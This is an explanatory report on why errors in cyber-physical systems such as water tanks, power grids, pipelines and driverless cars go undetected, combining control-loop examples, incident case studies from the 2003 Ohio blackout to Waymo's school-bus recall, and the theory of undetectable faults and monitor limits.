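# Undetected errors in autonomous cyber-physical systems: what real-time anomaly monitoring can and cannot catch

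## What does it mean for an error in a cyber-physical system to go undetected?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and control over a network. Examples include water works, power grids, gas plants, drones and driverless cars. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides the work of such a system into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. In factories and utilities, the computers, controllers and networks are called operational technology. They differ from office IT in that a wrong number in memory can cause a physical action, such as opening a valve.

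An error in a cyber-physical system goes undetected when neither a program nor a person identifies it in time to act. The definition includes timing because most errors are discovered eventually, if only through physical effects such as water on the floor.

### Once round the control loop

One example is a water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and walls 3 metres high. Water flows in from a main through a flow meter. A pump draws it out for customers, and a controller sets the pump's speed to keep the water 2 metres deep. The tank is the plant, the engineering term for the physical process being controlled.

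The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, here the depth of the water, and sends the reading over the network to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. It sends the command to an actuator, the device that acts on the plant, which here is the pump. The pump speeds up or slows down, the water level changes, and the sensor measures it again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

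Operators supervise the control loop through a screen, where they read the water level and change the set point. In a system spread over a region, a control centre polls each site every few seconds or once a minute and handles the alarms. The operator therefore never looks at the water, only at a number that has passed through a sensor, a controller, a network and a server, any of which can corrupt it.

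The arithmetic of the tank is a flow balance:

rate of level change = (inflow − outflow) / area

The water level stays constant while 6 cubic metres flow in and the pump removes 6 cubic metres every hour. If the pump stops when the water is 2 metres deep, the level rises by 0.6 metres an hour and reaches the brim in 100 minutes.

*Physical AI* (2026) defines an open-loop controller as one that chooses its commands without measuring the result, and a closed-loop controller as one that uses measurements to correct itself, as a thermostat does. This correction makes automation work, but it also hides faults. Suppose the tank cracks and leaks half a cubic metre an hour. With the pump fixed at 6 cubic metres an hour, the level would drop 5 centimetres an hour, and someone would notice by the next day. With the loop closed, the controller slows the pump to 5.5 and the level stays at 2 metres, so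 the screen shows a healthy tank and the only sign of the leak is that the pump is running slightly slow.

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) gives the general rule that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, demonstrated this with drones. They made 247 flights with a quadcopter whose blades were intact, 10% damaged or 15% damaged. At 10% the drone flew almost exactly the path of an undamaged one. At 15% it sometimes shot upwards out of control, and near 30% it did so consistently. The warning was in the rotor speeds, which showed the controller compensating for the damage. As damage increased, each measurement resembled the previous one more closely. This signal was faint at 10% damage, where the similarity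 was higher for a damaged drone than for a healthy one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 15% damage the figure rose to 76%.

### When the controller is learned

The tank's controller could be a one-line rule that runs the pump faster the higher the water rises above 2 metres. A learned controller instead gets some or all of its behaviour from a model trained on data. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces the shift to learned control in four stages. Controllers first chose actions using an explicit model of the plant. Engineers then fitted that model to past data, later used live data to tune the controller's settings, and finally dropped the physical model so that the system learns its control law directly. According to the paper, that last step gives up the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems need.

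Learned controllers are already used in heavy industry. In October 2025 the automation company Yokogawa reported that its reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, 2025). Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system in a way that kept that system's safety functions (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*).

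Errors are harder to catch without the one-line rule. An engineer who has the rule can work out what the pump should be doing at 2.3 metres and see at once whether the controller is wrong. With a neural network, there may be no independent statement of the right answer, in which case a wrong decision looks the same as a right one.

A learned controller also changes the data it receives, so its inputs can differ from the training data and its mistakes affect its next inputs. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) points out that a small error on the training data therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in operation. For example, suppose a network is trained on ten years of logs from the tank, during which the old controller kept the water between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. The network fits the logs closely, but once it is installed, a slight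 bias lets the level creep to 2.3 metres. This input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), so nothing in the logs constrains what the network does next.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, mathematically analyses a network that runs on top of a conventional stabilising controller. Engineers usually cannot switch off the existing controller while they collect training data, so the data mix the plant's own behaviour with the disturbances that controller was correcting. The trained network therefore starts out slightly wrong. If the plant responds at all to the wrong part of the network's commands, it settles away from the ideal state, by a distance that the conventional controller keeps bounded. The resulting loss in performance grows roughly with the square of that distance. Lippi's analysis holds only near the normal operating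 point, and the test case is a simulated joint, so the work does not show how far a real plant would stray. But a steady, bounded offset is hard to detect because it may not push any reading outside its usual range.

### Fault, error, failure and attack

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In a water tank, for example, moisture in the level sensor is a fault, a stored reading of 2.0 metres when the water is at 2.4 metres is an error, and an overflow is a failure.

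The chain from fault to error to failure often ends before a failure occurs. A fault can lie dormant, like a software bug that takes effect only above 2.8 metres. An error can disappear before it does any harm because a new reading overwrites it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while it is present but undetected, and latent errors matter most for monitoring.

An attack, in the same scheme, is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. It usually exploits a vulnerability, which is a weakness already present in the system. An intruder who rescales the level sensor through an unprotected connection can produce the same false 2.0 as the moisture did. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, count both faults and attacks as anomalies and argue that telling them apart is often impractical while the system is running. The distinction still matters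 when designing the monitor, because an intruder, unlike moisture, can study the monitor and work around it.

Control engineers use some of these words differently, which causes confusion when the two groups read each other's papers. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines an error as the gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure as permanent. A pump that cuts out for ten minutes and restarts has failed in the computing sense, but IFAC would call this a malfunction. The computing sense of "error" is wider and suits learned controllers better, because it includes wrong settings and bad decisions as well as wrong numbers.

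### Detecting, locating, recovering

A monitor is a program that reads a running system's data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The simplest kind checks each reading against fixed limits, such as 1.5 and 2.5 metres for the tank, and would not detect the leak.

A better monitor uses the flow balance. During the leak, the meter shows 6 cubic metres an hour coming in and the pump's speed implies 5.5 going out, so the level should rise by 5 centimetres an hour, but the sensor shows no change. The difference between the measured and predicted levels is called the residual, and here it reveals the leak.

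Residuals are never exactly zero, even when the tank is working normally, because ripples disturb the level reading and flow meters are slightly inaccurate. So the monitor raises an alarm only when the residual passes a threshold. If it is too low, ripples set off false alarms, which are alarms raised while the system is working normally. If it is too high, the monitor misses small errors and is slow to catch growing ones. The time from the start of an error to the alarm is the detection delay. What counts as a long delay depends on the plant. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.0 metres and the inflow then rises to 7 while the pump stays at 6. The water climbs 10 centimetres an hour and overflows after ten hours. An alarm after two hours leaves eight hours to act.

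Detection establishes only that something is wrong. IFAC keeps it separate from isolation, which finds the kind of fault and its location, and from identification, which finds its size and how it changes over time. The leak shows why. At least four different faults produce exactly the same readings:

- The tank leaks half a cubic metre an hour.
- The inflow meter reads half a cubic metre an hour too high.
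- The pump moves half a cubic metre an hour more than its speed implies.
- The level sensor drifts downwards by 5 centimetres an hour. The controller slows the pump to hold the reading at 2 metres, and the real water level rises.

The monitor's alarm is correct in every case, but the right response depends on the fault. A leaking tank needs a repair crew, but its inflow can continue. A tank with a drifting sensor will overflow in 20 hours unless somebody cuts the inflow or speeds up the pump.

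A system can recover, meaning return to correct service, without anyone detecting an error. Avižienis and colleagues call automatic compensation for faults "masking" and warn that it can conceal the gradual loss of the system's spares. If a tank has two level sensors and the software switches to the second without reporting that the first has failed, the operators may learn of the first failure only when the second sensor fails too.

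### Where an error gets lost

Between the plant and a person who can do something about it, an error can drop out of sight at five points.

1. No sensor measures it. Contaminated water enters the tank at the normal rate. The instruments measure depth and flow, and both are perfect. This is an undetectable error, one that leaves the available measurements exactly as some normal operation would, and no cleverness in the monitor can make up for the missing instrument.

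2. The readings stay within their normal range. The leak again: the level sits at 2 metres, and the pump's speed is one it reaches on plenty of ordinary days. The evidence exists, but only for someone who compares the pump's speed with the inflow and the level.

3. The monitor misses it. Here the monitor does make the comparison, but after a run of false alarms an engineer has raised the threshold to 10 centimetres an hour. The leak produces a residual of 5.

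4. The alarm system fails. The monitor raises the alarm and the message never arrives, because the network is down or the alarm server has stalled. This can be deliberate. NIST's list of possible incidents includes blocked or delayed information, unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds, and false information sent to operators to disguise such changes.

5. Nobody reads the alarm, or nobody believes it. It is the third alarm from that tank this week and the other two were ripples, so the operator clears it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in several countries, warns that erroneous alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. It also warns of the opposite habit, in which operators rely on the AI so heavily that they miss whatever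 it misses.

The remedies differ from point to point. A better algorithm can help at the second and third points but not at the first, where the tank needs another instrument. The points also interact. For example, an engineer who raises the threshold to win back the operators' trust moves errors from the fifth point to the third.

### Who is watching

How much the last point matters depends on how people fit into the system. With a human in the loop, the controller proposes a change, such as a new pump speed, and makes it only after an operator approves. With a human on the loop, the controller acts by itself while an operator watches the screen and can override it. In unattended operation, no one watches continuously, though somebody may drive out once a week or get a text message when an alarm goes off.

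The term "human in the loop" is used loosely. NIST applies it to systems that control nothing automatically, such as a door sensor whose alarm prompts a guard to investigate. CISA advises operators of industrial plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that where AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". This warning applies most to a human on the loop, who is supposed to step in but has to notice the problem first.

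Whether a person can check each control action depends partly on how fast the plant changes. An operator could approve every change to the tank's pump, since even a dead pump leaves 100 minutes to respond, but a drone in flight corrects its rotors too quickly for anyone to approve each correction. NIST notes that some processes need automatic controllers because people cannot reliably meet their timing requirements. Unattended operation is not new. Small installations that run on programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that switch pumps and valves, generally have no central server or operator screen. An alarm at such a site has no effect unless engineers connect the monitor to something that can act, such as a valve that shuts off the inflow, or to somebody's phone.

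## How have errors gone unnoticed in real systems?

The first two of the five cases below involve fully staffed control rooms, and official investigators reconstructed them almost minute by minute. The last case, Waymo's fleet of driverless cars, gets the most space because the cars' controller is partly learned and because regulators have published much of the correspondence.

### The Ohio control room, August 2003

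On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines carrying power for the utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees in northern Ohio and switched off, one after another. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the resulting blackout found that FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled while processing an alarm at 14:14, before the first line failed at 15:05.

The operators stopped receiving alarms, and on an ordinary afternoon a lack of alarms means that the grid is fine. Data from the grid still reached their screens, though a page that normally refreshed in a few seconds could take nearly a minute. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed too. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. These failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the server but did not check with the control room that the alarms were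 working again.

FirstEnergy's operators were on duty throughout, but their first hints of trouble came by telephone, when a neighbouring utility and others reported line failures that the alarms had not shown. A regional coordinator also monitored the grid from its own control room and might have helped, but an analyst there had turned off the automatic running of its main analysis program to fix a problem and forgotten to turn it back on.

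At about 15:42, some 88 minutes after the alarms stopped and just after the third line failed, a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff that the system was not updating. A fourth line, overloaded by the loss of the others, switched off 24 minutes later, and within minutes the cascading failure had cut power to about 50 million people. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line switched off could have prevented the cascade.

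To detect when an alarm program has stopped working, engineers usually have it send a heartbeat, a signal at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops, a separate alarm goes off. That second alarm has to reach the people who rely on the program. In Akron, the pages about the failed servers went to the IT staff, and the operators kept working without alarms.

### The pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, July 2010

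On 25 July 2010, at 17:58, an Enbridge oil pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, tore open along about two metres of its length. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that control-room staff in Edmonton, Canada, received repeated alarms but explained them away for more than 17 hours.

The leak began as staff were finishing a planned shutdown of the line, when they expected its pressure to fall. When they restarted it early the next morning, more oil went in than came out, and the leak-detection software raised further alarms. A leak produces those readings, but so does column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms where the pressure is low and the pipe has to refill before oil comes out at the far end. The staff decided it was column separation and pumped harder to refill the pipe. Their two attempts released 81% of the approximately 843,000 US gallons of oil that escaped.

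Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes. Staff broke this rule and continued to misread the leak as column separation across shift changes. Residents had been calling the emergency number about a smell since the evening of the rupture, and firefighters went out to look for a natural gas leak, but none of this information reached the control room in Edmonton. At 11:17 the next morning, a worker from a local gas utility telephoned to report oil on the ground.

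The monitor had detected an error but could not distinguish a leak from a vapour pocket, so the staff assumed the more familiar of the two. A rule that shut the pipeline down automatically after ten minutes would have stopped both attempts, but it would also have halted the line for some harmless vapour pockets.

### Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Iran has published no investigation, so what is known comes mainly from researchers who analyzed its code, including a team at the security company Symantec and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner.

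The Stuxnet worm infected the industrial controllers that ran a uranium enrichment plant. One version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. Langner found that this version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens showed the plant running normally. A later version spun the rotors too fast and then slowed them almost to a stop.

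Staff on duty at Natanz and the international inspectors who visited regularly could see workers removing broken centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. This model of centrifuge often broke down anyway, so the failures could have an innocent explanation.

The worm was discovered from outside the plant in June 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, examined a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. Symantec dated the earliest known speed-changing version to June 2009, and later found an older version that had been in circulation by November 2007.

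No alarm threshold would have caught the replay, because the screens showed genuine readings recorded earlier during normal operation. The worm could not hide the broken machines, which were evidence that something was wrong.

### A dam in western Norway, April 2025

On 7 April 2025, intruders logged in to an internet-accessible control panel at Risevatnet, a small dam in western Norway that supplies a fish farm, and fully opened a valve. According to the Norwegian trade press, the owner suspected a weak password.

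The panel displayed the change, but nobody was looking at it when the valve opened, and the owner discovered the change about four hours later. The extra flow caused no damage because it was about 500 litres a second, and the riverbed can take about 20,000. A three-minute video of the panel's screen later appeared on Telegram, and in August the head of Norway's police security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers.

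The equipment treated this as a valid command from a logged-in user. A monitor could still have caught it by checking whether anyone had planned to open the valve, or by alerting the owner's phone whenever someone opened it. The four-hour release did no harm only because the river had room for the extra water.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo operates driverless taxis. Its driving software relies partly on trained models, including some that predict what other road users will do. Under Texas law, traffic must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) extended, and must stay stopped until the bus moves again. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped.

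Waymo explained the error in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The software has long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

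The old feature had caused no such trouble until it received the new predictions. The car's sensors remained fully functional, according to Waymo, and no collision resulted. A hardware monitor would therefore have found no fault. A check on whether the car had detected the bus would also have passed, because the car had slowed or stopped for it. The error was in the decision that followed, and catching it would have required an independent rule such as "never move while a stop arm is out".

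**Who recorded it.** No safety operator sits in these cars, so detection depended on recordings that people reviewed afterwards. Two sets of recordings existed.

The first came from the Austin school district's buses. All 519 have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. An assistant chief of the district's police described the process in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software flags a possible violation and sends the footage to the camera company, BusPatrol, whose staff filter it. The school police then decide whether to send a fine to the car's registered owner.

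The Austin school district's cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district issued each fine separately, among more than 6,700 it sent to all drivers that autumn. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that district officials recognised a problem in October, by which time the cameras had recorded 12 violations. So the cameras worked as an external monitor from the start, but nobody was counting the violations by vehicle owner.

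Waymo's own field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on too early. The company only later identified this as the first known case of the defect. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in how often cars were passing extended stop arms and found the cause.

It is uncertain whether the district's recordings or Waymo's known cases came first. The district's count begins on 19 August, a month before Waymo's first known case, but that is the start of term and may not be the date of the first violation. Either way, the cameras recorded the cars independently of Waymo, and they probably caught some violations with another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the district's 19 recordings either had a different cause or had not been matched to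 the defect when Waymo filed its report.

The regulator learned of the problem in a third way, from a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation on 17 October, lists only the incident in that report and none from the manufacturer. In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. The date matches Waymo's first known case, but nothing shows that the two are the same event. Waymo told NewsNation that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

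Waymo decided on 30 October, 38 days after its first known case, to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the recall software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a letter dated 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and, if so, whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Eight days later Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. By then every car had been running the corrected software for more than three weeks, so the recall changed nothing in the cars, but it put the defect, its cause and the dates on the public record.

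The main dispute is whether the correction worked. Lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, that five violations had occurred after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused. The five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because the last was recorded on 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software.

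Later violations are stronger evidence. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police chief said that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News reported two or three more violations after the test.

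The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August. Six came after the 19 violations recorded in the autumn, so the rate in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week to roughly one every two or three weeks, though the later period includes the winter holidays. If the number of Waymo cars on the road stayed about the same, the correction prevented a large share of the violations there, but not all.

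When a Waymo car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice from elsewhere. This happened in at least one school bus violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

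It was daylight and the weather was clear. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not explained the wrong answer. The recall's account does not fit this event, because the car waited and asked for help. The error came from the person assigned to prevent such errors, so correcting the software's priorities would not have helped.

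The number of other violations that involved remote staff is not public. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo what role remote assistance played and requested video of any involvement. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Comparing Waymo cars with human drivers requires the number of encounters, because neither Austin's 19 recordings of Waymo cars nor its 6,700 fines overall gives a rate without it.

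On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed.

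Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) noted from the regulator's filing that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The total must differ a good deal from Austin's tickets, about three quarters of which date from before the correction was complete. Incidents in other cities may explain part of the gap. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, whereas Reuters counted six. Incidents that never led to a ticket may explain the rest.

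Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a citation requires a bus with a camera, a reviewer who confirms the violation and a police force that sends the fine. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

How long the error went unnoticed depends on who should have noticed. Waymo's engineers took a few weeks from the first known case to find the cause. The district's police argued to The Texas Tribune that the company knew earlier, because it paid each ticket on time. A paid ticket shows that somebody at Waymo handled the fine, but not that an engineer saw a pattern. The district had the footage and did not notice the pattern until October.

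### Where each error was lost

These five cases cannot show how common undetected errors are. They are known because the damage was large, because the intruders published a video, or because someone outside the system happened to have a camera or a telephone. They leave out errors that nobody found and errors that a monitor caught early but nobody wrote about. The cases also do not show that unattended operation is more dangerous than supervised operation, since people were on duty in three of them. The evidence is also uneven, since the first two cases had full official investigations and none has been published for Stuxnet.

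The table places each case at one of the five points where an error can get lost. These placements are judgements. Waymo has two rows because the violation of 12 January took a different course.

| Case | Where the error was lost | Who was watching | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Point 4: the alarm system failed | Operators on duty | Outside callers, then the operators | About 88 minutes |
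| Marshall, 2010 | Point 5: staff did not believe the alarms | Operators on duty | A gas utility worker | Over 17 hours |
| Stuxnet | Point 1: no true measurement reached the screens | Operators on duty | An antivirus company | A year or more |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Point 5: nobody was there to read the panel | Nobody continuously | The owner | About 4 hours |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Point 2: a wrong decision looked like normal driving | Nobody in the car | Bus cameras and Waymo's field monitoring | Weeks to find the cause |
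| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | Point 5: a person gave the wrong answer | A remote assistant, on request | Video evidence, reviewed afterwards | Not published |

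## Which errors can no monitor detect?

Even without an intruder, a fault can be as undetectable as Stuxnet's replay was. A small change to the water tank can produce two such faults.

### Two faults the tank can hide

Suppose the tank now serves a larger district. The main delivers a steady 20 cubic metres an hour through the inflow meter, and the water flows by gravity to customers through an unmetered outlet pipe. The monitor reads only the inflow meter and the level sensor.

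The tank cracks and leaks 0.002 cubic metres a second, or 7.2 cubic metres an hour. Its floor is 10 square metres, so the level falls 0.72 metres an hour, and a tank that starts at 2 metres is empty in under three hours. The level would fall at the same rate if customers drew an extra 7.2 cubic metres an hour instead. Both instruments give the same readings in both cases, so the monitor receives the same input and raises an alarm in both or in neither. An outlet meter would distinguish the two cases, because the extra demand, unlike the leak, flows through the outlet pipe.

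The other fault is in the level sensor, which has read 40 centimetres too low since it was installed. When the water stands at 2.4 metres, the sensor reads 2.0. The flow balance predicts only changes in the level, and the sensor measures those correctly, so the residual stays at zero. An outlet meter does not help, because a healthy tank that started 40 centimetres lower would produce the same record. A second level sensor exposes the offset, and so does a float switch at a known height. If the sensor had slipped by 40 centimetres while the monitor was running, the reading would have jumped by more than any plausible flow could explain.

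| Error | Level sensor and inflow meter only | Outlet meter added | Second level sensor added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 7.2 cubic metres an hour | Hidden | Exposed | Hidden |
| Level sensor 40 cm low from the start | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Level sensor drifts down 5 cm an hour | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Contaminated water | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

"Exposed" here means detected, not located.

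### The general rule

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out which errors stay hidden in any plant that linear equations can describe. Their model has two lines:

E · dx/dt = A·x + B·u

y = C·x + D·u

Here x is the state of the plant, such as its water levels and pressures, and y is the list of sensor readings. The unknown inputs, u, are any influences on the plant or its sensors that are not reported to the monitor. For a water network, these include leaks, changes in demand and failures of pumps and sensors. The matrix A describes how the state evolves, C describes what the sensors measure, and B and D describe where the unknown inputs enter. E allows the model to include relations that hold at every instant, such as the rule that the flow into a pipe junction equals the flow out. The model omits known inputs,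 such as the metered inflow, because the monitor can calculate and subtract their effect.

For the tank, the model reduces to this:

rate of level change = (known flows / area) + u₁

reading = level + u₂

Leaks and unmetered demand both belong in u₁, so no monitor can tell them apart using the readings. Sensor faults belong in u₂.

An undetectable error produces the same readings as some normal run, which may begin from a different starting state. Because the model is linear, subtracting the normal run from the faulty one leaves a hidden motion of the plant that, combined with the error, changes no reading at any time. Control engineers call these hidden motions the plant's zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an error is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics.

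In the sensor offset example, the water is at 2.4 metres in the faulty run and 2.0 metres in the normal run, a difference of 0.4. The sensor fault contributes −0.4, so the two add up to zero for as long as the fault lasts.

The same subtraction shows what else can hide in the tank once both flows have meters:

- If only the sensor can fail, the difference in level has to stay constant, because no unknown flow exists to change it. A constant offset can hide and a drift cannot.
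- If only a leak can occur, an unchanged reading means an unchanged level, so no leak can hide.
- If both can occur together, a sensor error can mask a leak of any size, provided that it matches the leak exactly at every moment.

For larger plants, engineers do this algebraically, by looking for a number s, a non-zero state x and a set of inputs g that satisfy (sE − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0. Each such s is an invariant zero. The hidden motion grows if the real part of s is positive, fades if it is negative, and persists if it is zero, as with the tank's offset.

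Pasqualetti and colleagues then compared three classes of monitor. A static monitor takes the readings from a single moment and checks whether any state of the plant could produce them. The "bad data detector" used in power grids works this way. In the tank, it would detect a disagreement between two level sensors but never a leak, because the water level during a leak is always one the tank could have normally. More generally, they proved that a static monitor cannot detect any error that acts only on the plant and not on the sensors.

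A dynamic monitor also uses the equations of the plant and the whole record of readings, as the flow-balance monitor does. It detects more errors than a static monitor and sometimes needs fewer sensors. An active monitor does the same and adds a test signal, such as a small change in the inflow, to check that the plant responds correctly.

In the worst case, the test signal does not help. Effects add up in a linear plant, so if an error alone does not alter the readings, then the error and the test signal together produce only the change predicted for the test signal. For example, if an operator briefly raises the inflow to the tank with the 40-centimetre offset, the reading rises by the predicted amount.

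*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still treats attacks through the zero dynamics as perfectly hidden from residual-based monitors, and extends the analysis to cases involving only some of the plant's inputs and outputs.

### Two power grids and a water network

The examples in the 2012 paper show how much depends on where the sensors are.

The first example is a small power grid with three generators and six buses, the points where lines meet. The loads at two buses change, and the monitor does not measure them. It measures the rotor angle and speed of the first generator, which gives two readings for two unknown inputs, but both readings come from the same machine. In the simulation, the second and third generators became unstable while the first continued to operate normally throughout.

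Pasqualetti and colleagues explain this by drawing the plant as a network in which each variable points to the variables it affects. If the starting state is known, detection requires as many separate paths from the unknown inputs to the sensors as there are unknown inputs. In this grid, every path ran through the same two variables in the first generator's part of the network, so no two paths were separate. This flaw in the layout would have existed for any values of the line and generator parameters.

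Replacing the speed reading with a voltage angle measured at the sixth bus gave two separate paths. Some hidden motions were still possible if the monitor did not know the starting state, and the paper counts these as vulnerabilities. But all four invariant zeros it lists have negative real parts, so these motions die away, whereas the hidden motion possible with the speed reading was unstable.

In the second example, an adversary falsifies readings from a standard test grid with 14 buses. The monitor receives the power entering or leaving at every bus, the flow on every line, and one rotor angle. An adversary who alters as few as four readings can go undetected by a static monitor. A dynamic monitor can detect any falsification, however many readings are altered, as long as the rotor angle is genuine. It can use the grid's equations to reconstruct the state of the whole network from that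 one reading, then compare every other reading with the reconstruction. The paper notes that protecting the rotor angle reading takes sophisticated and costly security. The calculation also leaves out noise, which could make the reconstruction much less accurate.

The third example is a model of a municipal water network with three tanks, two reservoirs, two pumps, 96 junctions, 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. An adversary who tampers with one sensor and one pump can steal water from a reservoir without any of the seven sensors showing a change. More pressure sensors elsewhere would make no difference, but a flow sensor between the reservoir and the pump would help, because the adversary would have to falsify its readings too.

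### When the readings are noisy

So far we have treated every error as either hidden or exposed. Real readings contain noise, so a monitor has to estimate how likely a record is. Demand at three in the morning seldom rises by 7.2 cubic metres an hour, so a monitor with a record of past nights could flag the leak as suspicious even without an outlet meter. There is a mathematical limit to how much suspicion the readings can justify.

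Take all the records that the plant might produce in normal operation, with their probabilities, and all those it might produce with the error. The total variation distance between the two is a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no record in common. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that for any test whatever, the rate of true alarms minus the rate of false alarms is at most this distance. Since a miss is the absence of a true alarm, it follows that

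false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The left-hand side equals 1 for a monitor that ignores its data and raises alarms at random. The distance is therefore the largest improvement any monitor can make over guessing.

The total variation distance is often hard to calculate, so engineers use a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To find it, take the records that the faulty plant produces, work out how many times more probable each one is with the error than without it, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Pinsker's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, then gives

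total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

when the logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose ripples and meter errors give the tank's residual a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and a fault shifts it by 2 millimetres. If the noise follows a bell curve, the KL divergence for one reading is half the square of the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation, which is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The distance is then at most √0.01, or 0.1, so the two error probabilities sum to at least 0.9. A monitor that uses a single reading and raises false alarms 5% of the time will therefore miss this fault at least 85% of the time, even if it uses machine learning.

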